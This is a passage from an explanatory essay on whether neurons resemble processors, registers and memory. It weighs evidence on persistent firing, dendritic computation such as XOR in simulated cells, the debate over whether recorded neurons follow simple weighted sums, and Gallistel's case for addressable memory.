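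### Cells that keep firing

Some neurons keep firing after their input has stopped, and this state does much better on these tests. *Persistent neural activity* (Major and Tank, 2004) reviews examples from several animals. The simplest is the turtle motoneuron, a cell that drives muscle. In a slice of spinal cord bathed in serotonin, a pulse of current starts the cell firing, a brief pulse of the opposite sign stops it, and pulses below a certain size do neither, so the cell in effect stores one bit.

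In 2002, Egorov and colleagues found that a single neuron could sustain several levels of firing. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, in layer V of the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, to the rest of the cortex. They bathed the slices in carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine. In most experiments they also blocked the transmitters glutamate and GABA, so that loops of cells exciting one another could not account for the result.

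The experimenters held each cell near its threshold and then injected current, typically for four seconds, which made it fire 15 to 40 times a second. When the current stopped, the cell settled to a slower, steady rate. At the higher dose of carbachol, 95 per cent of 39 cells did this. The team usually ended the firing after 40 to 60 seconds, but let it run for up to 13 minutes without seeing it die out. A second identical pulse raised the steady rate, and a third raised it again. Cells rose three to seven levels before reaching a ceiling, which averaged about 10 spikes a second. Six-second pulses of opposite current lowered the rate in steps. Major and Tank put the most levels recorded in one cell at around 12.

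The drug tests point to a likely mechanism in which each spike lets in calcium, the calcium opens channels that admit more positive charge, and that charge brings on the next spike. Atropine and pirenzepine, which block one class of acetylcholine receptor, prevented the effect, as did removing calcium from the bath or binding it inside the cell. Nifedipine, which blocks one type of calcium channel, weakened the effect, and flufenamic acid, which blocks a calcium-activated current of positive ions, abolished it. *Mechanism of Graded Persistent Cellular Activity of Entorhinal Cortex Layer V Neurons* (2006) presents a model in which small variations in calcium do not disturb the firing. If the model is right, the cell does something like what the memory chip does when it restores a weakened bit.

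These cells therefore hold a value for minutes. Other neurons can read it by receiving the spikes, without affecting the firing rate. Brief pulses too weak to start the firing also did not change the rate, and lowering a cell's voltage by 20 millivolts for less than two seconds had no lasting effect.

These neurons are harder to write to than a register. A pulse raises or lowers the firing rate from its current level, so the result depends on the old value, as with a counter. To set a cell to its third level without knowing its present one, an experimenter would have to silence it with 5 to 10 seconds of strong opposite current, then give three four-second pulses. One write would take about 20 seconds, although pulses under a second worked in some cells. The neurons also hold much less than a register in a modern processor, which holds 64 bits. Seven firing levels and silence make eight states,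 or three bits, and twelve levels make a little under four bits.

Neurons may have a rough equivalent of the load signal, which makes a register store its input. *Comparison of Properties of Medial Entorhinal Cortex Layer II Neurons* reports that without carbachol, none of 40 cells from layer II of the entorhinal cortex kept firing after a pulse. *Persistent Firing in Hippocampal CA1 Pyramidal Cells in Young and Aged Rats* reports that persistent firing in the hippocampus also depends on carbachol. Acetylcholine, which carbachol mimics, might then determine whether a cell stores its input or only responds to it. But acetylcholine reaches many cells together, so it could not select one of them, as the electrode did in the slice. It may also be more like the power supply than a load signal, because the current that sustains the firing seems to need it throughout.

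### Whether this happens in a living brain

Slices with added drugs are an artificial setting, and attempts to reproduce the effect in live animals have had little success. Major and Tank describe cells in the goldfish brainstem that hold a steady firing rate for each position of the eye. In awake fish, current pulses through an electrode failed to shift those rates, which suggests that the circuit maintains them, though distant dendrites might still play a part. In live mice, *Spontaneous persistent activity in entorhinal cortex modulates cortico-hippocampal interaction in vivo* (2012) found entorhinal cells that stayed active through several cycles of a sleep-like rhythm, but current injections like those used in slices failed to produce this activity. Major and Tank also doubt whether the calcium-activated current could switch off fast enough to explain how abruptly firing often drops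 in behaving animals.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* (Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues, 2026). The team used a virus to reduce the amount of one ion channel, TRPC4, in the hippocampus of mice. In brain slices, fewer treated cells kept firing after a pulse, while most of their other electrical properties stayed normal. The team then trained mice on a T-shaped maze in which the animal visits one arm, waits 30 seconds and must then choose the other. Control mice chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time and treated mice about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. During the wait, some cells in control mice stayed active for the whole delay, but most of those in treated mice fell quiet within 7.5 seconds.

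This is good evidence that a property of single cells helps to sustain firing in a behaving animal. It does not show that a cell can sustain firing alone, since each cell still receives input from thousands of others while the mouse is in the maze, and weakening many cells at once also weakens whatever they do together. Saber Marouf and colleagues found that the firing maintained a representation of the mouse's current location, not of which arm it had visited, which is what a programmer would have stored in a register for this task.

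### Memory in the timing of spikes

*Cracking the Brain's Code* (Tang, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, makes a much broader claim about work that Paul Bogdan's group published in Nature Communications in 2025. Tang writes that earlier models assumed firing was random and "memoryless", and that the group was the first to show otherwise. In Tang's account, neurons have a "causal fractal memory", in which past activity influences later activity over many time scales.

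If a neuron's firing is memoryless, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance of a spike in the next millisecond is the same however long ago the last one came. Strictly speaking, the pause after every spike already rules this out, and Swindale, Spacek and colleagues (2023) note in *Spontaneous activity in cortical neurons is stereotyped and non-Poisson* that most earlier tests had reached the same conclusion. Evidence that past activity is related to firing over long periods is not new either. In *Near Scale-Free Dynamics in Neural Population Activity of Waking/Sleeping Rats*, Safonov, Isomura and colleagues (2010) found structure in the intervals between a neuron's spikes on scales of up to several minutes.

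Bogdan's group studied such structure with multifractal analysis, which measures how fluctuations in spike timing grow over longer stretches. If successive intervals were independent, a stretch 100 times as long would have fluctuations about 10 times as large. When intervals depend on one another, the fluctuations grow differently, and in a multifractal signal the large and small ones grow at different rates. Tang reports that these patterns can be used to tell whether a network is wired like a branching tree or a dense mesh. In artificial spiking networks trained to integrate, differentiate or delay a signal, one neuron's pattern was enough to identify the task. COMPASS, a research centre at the University of Michigan, adds that the patterns change little with the input but strongly with the wiring.

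That finding is evidence against interpreting the result as storage inside the cell. An integrate-and-fire neuron with memoryless input retains nothing after each reset, so its intervals are independent. In a network with loops, the same neuron receives input that depends on past activity, so its spikes do too. If the timing reveals the wiring, at least some of the memory is in the wiring. Isolating the cell's share would require a control like the one Egorov and colleagues used, with the synapses blocked. The USC work supports the claim that a neuron's firing depends on its history, but not the stronger claim that the neuron stores that history in a form that could be looked up.

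### State without registers

Calling a neuron "a processor with state" is right about the state but understates how much there is. An accurate description would need the voltage, the condition of several kinds of channel, the calcium level, the strength of each of thousands of synapses and the current stock of proteins. The word "processor" is still a problem because, as the last section explained, there is no program.

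The comparison with registers fails mainly because of how the values change. In the teaching computer, putting a new number in the accumulator leaves the address register as it was, and programmers constantly rely on this separation. In a neuron, a single spike resets the voltage, inactivates sodium channels, raises the calcium level and alters the synapses at the far end of the axon. Even the entorhinal cell's steady firing rate, the closest thing to a stored number in a single neuron, consists of spikes that cause all these changes several times a second.

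## How much one neuron can compute

The integrate-and-fire model adds up its inputs and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. Neuroscientists agree that this simplifies real neurons, but they disagree about how much it leaves out. Two groups published results in 2026 that seem to conflict. Christopher Lynn, a physicist at Yale, reported that a weighted sum of inputs accounts for most of the activity of recorded neurons. A team led by Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that single human neurons are hard to imitate even with a deep neural network, an artificial network with several layers of simple units between its input and its output. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, an AlphaGalileo press release that quotes Segev, likens human neurons to microchips.

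If neurons are that complicated, it might be right to call them processors after all, and estimates of the brain's computing power would have to count many more arithmetic operations per neuron.

### What a weighted sum cannot do

The usual test case is exclusive-or (XOR), an operation on two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To compute it, a point neuron must spike when input A or input B is active alone and stay silent otherwise. If its threshold is 25 millivolts above rest, A alone must raise the voltage by at least 25 millivolts, and so must B. The two together then raise it by at least 50, and the cell spikes when it should be silent. The same problem arises whatever the weights and threshold, so a point neuron gets at most three of the four cases right.

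A few of McCulloch and Pitts's model cells can compute XOR together. One can fire for "A and not B", another for "B and not A", and a third when either of those fires. A single neuron that computed XOR would therefore do the work of a small network of these cells.

### Branches that act as extra units

To do this work, a neuron must combine some of its inputs before they reach the cell body. NMDA receptors, found at many excitatory synapses, make this possible. These synapses use the transmitter glutamate, which acts mainly on AMPA and NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them, but at the resting voltage magnesium ions plug most NMDA receptor channels even when glutamate is bound. The ions leave and let current through only when other inputs have already raised the voltage nearby.

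A formula that Jahr and Stevens published in 1990, and that most detailed neuron models use, gives the fraction of NMDA channels that are free of magnesium at a local voltage *V* in millivolts. At a typical magnesium concentration it is

fraction = 1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(−0.062 *V*))

The current also depends on how far *V* is from about 0 millivolts, where the electrical push on the ions vanishes. Multiplying the two gives the current through one active NMDA synapse. It is shown here relative to its value at −70 millivolts, alongside the current through an AMPA synapse, which has no plug.

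| Local voltage | Channels unplugged | NMDA current | AMPA current |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −55 mV | 11% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| −40 mV | 23% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| −25 mV | 43% | 3.5 | 0.4 |

An AMPA synapse has less effect as its neighbours become active, while an NMDA synapse has more. If enough NMDA synapses on one stretch of dendrite are active together, they unblock one another, and the branch produces a large local response called an NMDA spike. The same synapses might have little effect if they were scattered over the whole cell.

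In principle, a neuron can compute XOR of two inputs, A and B, with two dendritic branches that produce NMDA spikes. Suppose A excites the first branch and inhibits the second through an inhibitory cell, while B does the reverse. A alone triggers a spike in the first branch, and B alone triggers one in the second. When both are active, inhibition keeps each branch below the voltage needed for a spike, and the cell body receives very little input. A point neuron with the same synapses would fail because it would add all the excitation and inhibition into one sum.

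Evidence from real tissue suggests that branches work separately. Polsky, Mel and Schiller reported in 2004 that when they stimulated two nearby spots on one thin dendrite in slices of rat cortex, the combined response showed a threshold like the one described above. When the spots were on different branches, the responses simply added up.

Gidon and colleagues found a different mechanism in human cells in 2020. They recorded from dendrites in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, and saw calcium spikes that were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to cause them and smaller when it was stronger. If input A or input B alone is just strong enough, the two together produce a smaller spike. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the upper dendrite as doing something like XOR, while the cell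 body does OR on the inputs it receives. The group measured the shape of the calcium spikes in tissue, but the XOR with two separate input pathways comes from a model cell that has such spikes, and nobody has shown that a person's neurons use XOR for anything.

### Copying a cell with an artificial network

The XOR result shows that a neuron can compute more than a point neuron can, but not how much more. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons and looking for the smallest network that succeeded.

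They began with an integrate-and-fire cell with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, and trained a network to predict from the input spikes of the preceding 80 milliseconds whether the cell would spike in the next millisecond. One hidden unit was enough. They measured accuracy as the chance that the network would rate a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond that had one than in a randomly chosen millisecond that didn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and this network scored 99.7. The learned weights decayed exponentially with the age of the input, and the team could read the cell's membrane time constant from them.

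The team then replaced this cell with a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rat cortex. The model has the reconstructed shape of a real cell, a dozen kinds of ion channel in its dendrites, and AMPA and NMDA receptors at its excitatory synapses. The one-unit network failed on this model, as did wider and deeper fully connected networks. A network designed for signals that change over time succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each, scoring 99.1 per cent. The final version of the paper, published in *Neuron* in 2021, gives a range of five to eight layers.

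When the team removed the NMDA receptors and left the AMPA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored as well as the deeper network had with both. The NMDA receptors were therefore the main reason the network needed depth, but the rest of the cell still took more than the single unit that was enough for the integrate-and-fire model. To see what the extra units do, the team also used a network to copy one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses. The network needed four hidden units, one of which responded best when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A point neuron with nine equal synapses would respond the same way to the reverse order.

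Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of the network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might exist that their training failed to find. They tried only two kinds of network. The difficulty of imitating a neuron also doesn't measure its computing power, just as the difficulty of imitating a turbulent stream doesn't measure the stream's. A seven-layer network that copies a neuron has fixed weights in all its layers, and the neuron can at most change the part that corresponds to its synapses, so it can't necessarily learn everything a seven-layer network can.

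### Human cells and rat cells

The Jerusalem group later turned the method into a score for comparing cells. *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, July 2026) compared 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from several layers of the cortex. According to Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, the group ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell with random input and trained the same three-layer network on every cell. The worse the network did, the higher the cell's score.

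The page with the trained networks, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, gives the formula and the results for every cell. If *a* is the accuracy score described above, as a fraction, the complexity index is

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − *a*)) / 2

so an accuracy of 0.999 gives 0 and an accuracy of 0.9 gives 1. The rat cells scored between 0.19 and 0.25, and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43, with no overlap. The averages are 0.22 and 0.38. Working backwards through the formula, the network ranked about 3 in every 1,000 pairs of milliseconds wrongly for a typical rat cell and about 6 for a typical human one. The difference between the species is consistent, but the same modest network copies both of them well.

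Dolan reports that total surface area predicted the score best of 58 measurements of the dendrites. Dolan also reports that the score rose when a cell was given human-like NMDA receptors, which are more numerous and respond more sharply to voltage. The anatomical difference is well established from real cells. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. In models, about 25 NMDA spikes can occur independently at the same time in a human cell from these layers, compared with about 14 in a rat cell, according to the review of human pyramidal neurons cited above.

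All 24 cells in the comparison are simulations. Their file names label the dendrites as passive, meaning that the branches have no voltage-sensitive channels apart from the NMDA receptors at the synapses. The simulations therefore lack the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human dendrites, and human cells might score even higher with them. The index also depends on the network used, because a much shallower or deeper one narrows the differences between cells.

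The university's press release on AlphaGalileo goes much further, presenting the finding as a comparison with "other mammals" and a possible explanation for human cognition. The study compared humans only with rats. Dolan mentions studying nonhuman primates as a future project. Without data from monkeys and apes, we can't tell whether the difference is specific to humans or related to having a large brain.

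### Training one simulated neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues had suggested using an artificial copy of a neuron to teach the neuron a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. Aizenbud and colleagues did something similar in *What can a neuron compute* (2026), with a method called TwinProp. A deep network first learns to copy a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell to within a millisecond. Because the copy is an ordinary artificial network, backpropagation, the standard training method for such networks, can calculate how a small change to any synapse would alter the output. TwinProp uses these calculations to adjust the strength of the cell's synapses and their position on its dendrites.

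After training, the simulated cell classified natural images and sounds much better than a point neuron or an integrate-and-fire cell. It also learned XOR, arbitrary logical rules, and 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are active. Parity extends XOR to more inputs, and it is especially hard for a weighted sum because changing any single input always reverses the right answer. A point neuron does best by spiking when five or more inputs are active, which gives the right answer for 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns, or 62 per cent. The simulated cell did markedly worse when the team removed its NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent mechanisms or collapsed its dendrites.

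An earlier study found much less computing power in the same type of cell. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* trained a detailed layer 5 model with active dendrites to sort patterns into two groups, in some cases after noise had flipped part of the input. The training used the perceptron rule, a simple method designed for single artificial units. The detailed cell did about as well as an artificial point neuron. The study used only excitatory synapses, which rules out some of the computations a dendrite could perform, but it suggests that a neuron's extra capacity appears only if the training can use the branches.

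Part of a neuron's computing capacity comes from where its synapses are. Nima Dehghani of MIT tested this in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron* (2026) with a toy example in which a unit has to reproduce a function built from pairwise products of six inputs. A plain weighted sum had an average squared error of 0.0437. Adding three nonlinear branches with randomly assigned inputs reduced it to 0.0393. Giving each branch a pair of inputs that the function multiplies reduced it to 0.0309. An unorganised network of random units needed 40 units to do as well.

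TwinProp has access to every synapse and is given the right answer for every example. It is not known whether anything in a living brain could move synapses to the right branches in this way, or whether a brain would ever use one cell to compute parity. The results show that the physics of a pyramidal cell, at least as the model represents it, allows one cell to do these things. Dehghani likewise calls them demonstrations in a computer model, not evidence of what living cells compute.

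### The evidence for a simple sum

Lynn (2025) studied the question using simultaneous recordings of many real neurons in the hippocampus and visual cortex of mice and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In each recording, Lynn treated one neuron as the output and others as inputs, and marked each cell as active or silent in every time bin. The preprint, *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, was published in *Nature Physics* in 2026 as *Simple input–output dependencies explain neuronal activity*.

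The method builds the least structured model that reproduces two kinds of measurement, namely how often the output cell is active and how often it is active together with each input cell. Nothing about combinations of inputs goes into the model. The result is

*P*(*y* = 1) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *y* is the output, each *x* is 1 if that input cell is active and 0 if not, *b* and the *w*s are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is a standard artificial neuron.

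Lynn then measured how much of the output's entropy, or uncertainty in bits, the model removes. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. In the mouse hippocampal recording, a typical cell is active in 1.3 per cent of bins, so guessing "silent" is nearly always right and the cell's entropy is only about 0.1 bits per bin. Direct dependencies, those on one input at a time, explained more than 90 per cent of the output entropy in the mouse recordings and 62 per cent in the worm. The hippocampal model also predicted how often the output coincided with pairs and triples of other cells, without being fitted to them. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) reports that Lynn had expected three types of dependency to explain roughly equal shares, and presents the result as support for McCulloch and Pitts.

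This is strong evidence that complicated interactions add little when predicting a recorded neuron from its recorded neighbours. Beniaguev and colleagues set their networks a different task, in which the input was every spike at every synapse. Lynn's input was the other cells that happened to be recorded, many of which may have no connection to the output cell. The fitted weights are statistical, as Lynn says according to Dehghani. The recordings also track calcium, which builds up and clears too slowly to show what happened in a given millisecond.

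### Combinations that rarely occur

Lynn's method should be able to detect a neuron that computes XOR if all four combinations of A and B are equally common, because knowing A alone then tells an observer nothing about the output, and the direct dependencies explain none of the entropy. Houman Safaai and Bernardo Sabatini of Harvard pointed out in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) that this fails when the combinations are not equally common.

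Neurons are silent most of the time, so two given inputs are seldom active together. Suppose both are active in one time bin out of 200. XOR and OR give different answers only in that bin, so a model that treats the cell as an OR gate, which a weighted sum can compute, is right in the other 199. Safaai and Sabatini ran a simulation with eight inputs in four pairs, where each pair followed an XOR rule and was active together 0.5 per cent of the time. A direct model captured 91 per cent of the information the inputs contained about the output, but about zero per cent when they kept the same rule and made all input combinations equally common. In the first case, the direct model also predicted the coincidences of pairs and triples of inputs with the output almost perfectly, so Lynn's second test doesn't rule out the problem.

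They looked for the same effect in the mouse hippocampal data that Lynn had released. For a target cell and three input cells, they estimated how often the target was active under each of the eight possible input combinations. They then held those eight response rates fixed, changed how often the combinations occurred, and recomputed the direct share of the available information. Across 776 sets of response rates, the median share was 75 per cent with the recorded frequencies, 68 per cent when each input kept its own rate but was independent of the others, and 46 per cent when all eight combinations were equally common.

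Of the 674 tables that had looked mostly direct, 324 no longer did when the frequencies were made equal. To check for noise, Safaai and Sabatini generated 13,480 artificial tables from truly additive cells, and none changed category. In a direct test, 673 of the 674 tables showed more interaction than an additive cell would produce. In visual cortex, where there was only enough data to analyse two inputs at a time, the drop was smaller, from 60 to 51 per cent during natural images.

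These figures apply only to the chosen tables and can't be used to estimate how many hippocampal cells compute something complicated. The pair selected groups of cells that were often active together because the effect is likely there. In a further check that did not require inputs to coincide with the output, the effect still appeared in 259 of 350 tables, but those tables had also passed a filter.

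Lynn's use of the real frequencies is also defensible. The rarest combination in a typical table occurred in 0.3 per cent of bins, and making it as common as the rest gives it a weight it never has in the animal. The real frequencies are the right ones for describing what the cell did during the recording. But they can hide most of the rule the cell follows, and so what it would do in a situation the mouse hadn't met. A neuron might be capable of XOR but almost always receive inputs for which OR gives the same result.

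### One neuron seen at three levels of detail

Dehghani's reply to Lynn, in October 2026, concerns what an observer can see. A measurement of a coastline gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, because a short ruler follows bays that a long one skips. Dehghani argues that the apparent complexity of a neuron also depends on the scale of observation, and works this out exactly for an invented cell. It has six inputs, each active half the time and independently of the others, on two branches of three. Its chance of spiking is

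*P*(*Y* = 1) = 0.06 + 0.40 (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄*x*₅*x*₆)

Each product is 1 only if all three inputs on that branch are active, which crudely models an NMDA spike. The cell therefore spikes with probability 0.06 if neither branch is complete, 0.46 if one is, and 0.86 if both are. Each branch is complete one time in eight, so the overall chance of a spike is 0.06 + 0.40 × 2/8 = 0.16, which gives the output an entropy of 0.634 bits.

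An observer who sees all six inputs knows which of the three cases applies. Neither branch is complete in 49 of the 64 equally likely input patterns, one is complete in 14, and both are complete in 1. Knowing the inputs reduces the average uncertainty about the spike from 0.634 to 0.478 bits, so they provide 0.157 bits of information (calculated before rounding). The best direct model captures 55 per cent of this information because each active input makes a complete branch more likely. The rest depends on the combination of inputs.

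Now suppose the observer sees only how many inputs are active on each branch, with the count capped at 2, as if the branch's response saturated. Two and three active inputs look the same, although only three complete the branch. A branch that reads 2 is complete one time in four, so a reading of 2 raises the chance of a spike by 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.10, whatever the other branch is doing. The chance of a spike is now 0.06, 0.16 or 0.26, depending on how many branches read 2. The two branches' effects add, so a direct model does very well, but the observer has lost all but 0.029 bits of the information.

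In the coarsest view, the observer sees only the average of the two counts, which stands in for the voltage at the cell body, so one full branch and one empty branch look the same as two half-full branches. The table gives the direct share at each level for two versions of the direct model. The simpler version assumes the counts have a straight-line effect, while the more flexible one allows each value to have any effect. The last column uses the flexible version.

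| What the observer sees | Available information | Direct share, straight line | Direct share, flexible | Share of total entropy that direct effects explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate inputs | 0.157 bits | 55.0% | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branch counts | 0.029 bits | 81.3% | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| One average | 0.024 bits | 98.9% | 100% | 3.7% |

The cell is the same in every row. It appears to become simpler because the observer can see less of what it responds to. When only one number is observed, the flexible model can't be missing any combinations. The effect depends on how the cell body weights the branches. If it weights them 60 to 40 instead of equally, the straight-line share in the last row drops from 98.9 to 78.4 per cent.

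This example is less damaging to Lynn than it first seems, because Lynn reported the quantity in the last column. That figure falls as the view gets coarser and never comes close to 90 per cent. Dehghani acknowledges this and says the numbers are not a model of Lynn's recordings. A high value in that column sets a firm limit. If direct dependencies explain more than 90 per cent of the output's entropy, everything else, including any dendritic event the recording missed, can improve the prediction of that output by at most the remaining 10 per cent. For the typical hippocampal cell above, that is about 0.01 bits per bin.

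The limit applies to predicting a cell's activity under the conditions of the recording, and a cell can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to how it works. Suppose a neuron computes XOR from A and B, and the recording also contains another cell, C, that receives the same inputs and computes the same thing. C's activity predicts the neuron's activity perfectly, so a direct model with one large weight on C explains all of the neuron's entropy. Dehghani's reply and Safaai and Sabatini's reply both give mathematical versions of this case. Near-duplicates are plausible in the hippocampal recording because it contains well over a thousand cells, though neither reply shows that they explain Lynn's 90 per cent.

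So the results on both sides can be correct. Safaai and Sabatini say the question requires a recording of one neuron together with all its inputs in a behaving animal, and no such recording exists yet. A more practical experiment, along lines Dehghani suggests, would be to silence single branches of a neuron in a living animal and see whether a direct model that predicted the cell's activity before still does.

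### A complicated rule without instructions

Even if the Jerusalem group is right about living neurons as well as simulated ones, a cell that computes 10-bit parity has no program. The small teaching computer would fetch an instruction to add each of the ten inputs to the accumulator, then more instructions to test whether the total is odd. In the simulated neuron, currents from the ten inputs interact on the dendrites and spread to the cell body. Changing the neuron's task meant changing the strength and position of its synapses.

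The seven layers in Beniaguev and colleagues' deep-network copy of a neuron are sets of fixed connections, not seven instructions in a row. The wiring determines the order in which the layers pass on their results. A dendrite's physical structure also sets the order of events, with a branch responding before the cell body because the current gets there first.

If Lynn is right, the nearest thing to a neuron in a computer is a single logic gate with many inputs, or at most a gate whose output is a probability. If dendrites compute as much in living neurons as they do in the models, a neuron is closer to a circuit of many gates, such as the adder in an arithmetic unit. An adder can compute far more than an AND gate, but neither fetches anything from memory.

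## Where memory is kept

The adder in a computer's arithmetic unit doesn't store the numbers it adds. They stay in memory outside the processor until an instruction fetches them by address. An animal often has to keep what it learns for months, far longer than a neuron's voltage, calcium level or firing rate lasts. Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores long-term memories in the strengths of its synapses, which also pass signals from cell to cell. Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, argues that synapses can't do this job and that the brain must contain something much closer to a computer's memory.

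### The von Neumann bottleneck

The three-instruction program did one addition but accessed memory seven times: four times to fetch instructions, including the halt, twice to fetch the numbers and once to store the result. In a present-day computer, an access to main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while an addition takes less than one. If all seven accesses went to main memory, the program would take about 700 nanoseconds, and the processor would spend nearly all of that time waiting. Fetching a number from main memory also uses several hundred times as much energy as adding two numbers, largely because charge has to move along comparatively long wires.

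All instructions and data pass through one connection between memory and processor, which the computer scientist John Backus named the von Neumann bottleneck in a 1977 lecture. Because of this bottleneck, a faster adder doesn't help much. Processors reduce the problem with caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold copies of recently used memory cells. Caches work badly when a program needs scattered addresses, which is why memory access slowed Pronold and colleagues' simulations of spiking networks.

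The separation of memory and processing is also a problem for artificial neural networks, because a computer has to bring each of a network's weights to the processor to use it. In the thesis *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, Scellier (2020) blames this separation for the slowness and energy cost of running such networks, and proposes training methods for hardware that merges the two, "just like brains do".

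### Memory in the connections

Chaudhuri and Fiete (2016), in a review of memory models, define memory as any change in a neural system's activity or connectivity that outlasts whatever triggered it. Most theories attribute memories that last longer than minutes to changes in connectivity. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The unity of storage and processing in nervous systems* explains that synaptic strengths store information but also determine how one cell responds to another, so they are a kind of code too. Unlike a computer, the brain doesn't copy a memory out of storage and then act on it.

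In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network with connections set in this way can recall a whole pattern from a damaged version.

Take four units, each of which is either 1 (active) or −1 (silent), and store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between units *i* and *j* is

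*w*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is the value of unit *i* in the pattern. Two units with the same value get a weight of 1, and two with different values get −1. No unit connects to itself.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

To update, a unit multiplies each other unit's value by the weight between them and adds up the results. It becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, −1, 1, −1). When unit 1 updates, its sum is

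(−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so it becomes 1, and the stored pattern is back after one update. The sums for units 2, 3 and 4 in the damaged pattern are −1, 1 and −1. These match the values they already have, so the network recovers whichever unit updates first.

The network found the pattern without an address, because three correct units were enough to restore the fourth. Engineers call this content-addressable memory. In an ordinary memory, an error in a single bit of the address retrieves the contents of a different location. On the teaching computer, an error in the last bit changes address 104 to 105, so the machine returns −23 instead of 35.

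The drawback is that memories share the same weights. To store (1, 1, −1, −1) too, the network adds that pattern's products to the existing weights. The connections between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3 then have a weight of −2, and the other four have a weight of 0. Both patterns are still stable, but recall is less reliable. Starting from the damaged pattern (−1, −1, 1, −1), the network recovers the first memory if unit 1 updates first, but if unit 4 updates first, it settles on (−1, −1, 1, 1), the second memory with every sign reversed. Larger networks do better, but a Hopfield network can hold only about 14 random patterns per 100 units before recall breaks down.

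The weight between units 1 and 2 is now 0, the sum of −1 from one memory and 1 from the other. It would also be 0 if the network had never learned anything, so nobody could work out from that weight what the network had stored. Gallistel considers this a fatal problem for the idea that synapses store facts.

### The case for a computer-like memory

Gallistel made the argument at length with Adam King in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, summarise the book's central claim as the need for a read-write memory that is addressable and symbolic. Such a memory is separate from processing and returns values unaltered when they are read. A process can find a value by its location, and the value represents something in the world, such as a distance.

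The argument is based on animal behaviour. A desert ant looking for food wanders over a winding course and then runs straight home. Gallistel describes some trips that cover more than a kilometre and take over an hour. To know the way back, the ant has to add each displacement to the sum of the previous ones, a method sailors call dead reckoning. The stored sum has to last until the next step without fading, in a form that can be added to. Suppose an ant is 100 metres from its nest and the stored distance fades by 1 per cent a second. If the ant stood still for a minute, the stored distance would fall to about 55 metres, and the ant would stop well short of home.

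Western scrub jays face a larger version of the problem. According to Gallistel's *Learning and Representation* (2008), a jay hides food in more than 30,000 places and finds it weeks or months later. Experiments by Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and others showed that jays also remember what they hid in each place, when they hid it, and which other jay was watching. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but a jay that has learned how fast worms rot will skip old worm caches and go to its peanuts. On Gallistel's account, the bird subtracts the remembered time of hiding from the present time and compares the result with its memory of how long worms take to rot. When it hid the worms, it couldn't have known which of these facts it would later need to combine.

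Storing each quantity separately takes far fewer cells than storing every combination. Suppose an animal has to remember ten quantities, each at one of 100 levels. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible combinations. With one neuron per combination, the animal would need about a billion times as many neurons as there are in a human brain. Ten storage cells with 100 levels each can represent the same combinations.

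The same saving applies to the circuits that use the quantities. A jay at one cache can set a course to any other, which amounts to subtracting one location from another. With 30,000 locations there are 30,000 × 29,999 such subtractions, or about 9 × 10⁸ (Gallistel gives 10¹⁰, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). A brain can't have a separate circuit for each, but a computer needs only one subtracting circuit, because it can bring any two stored numbers to it.

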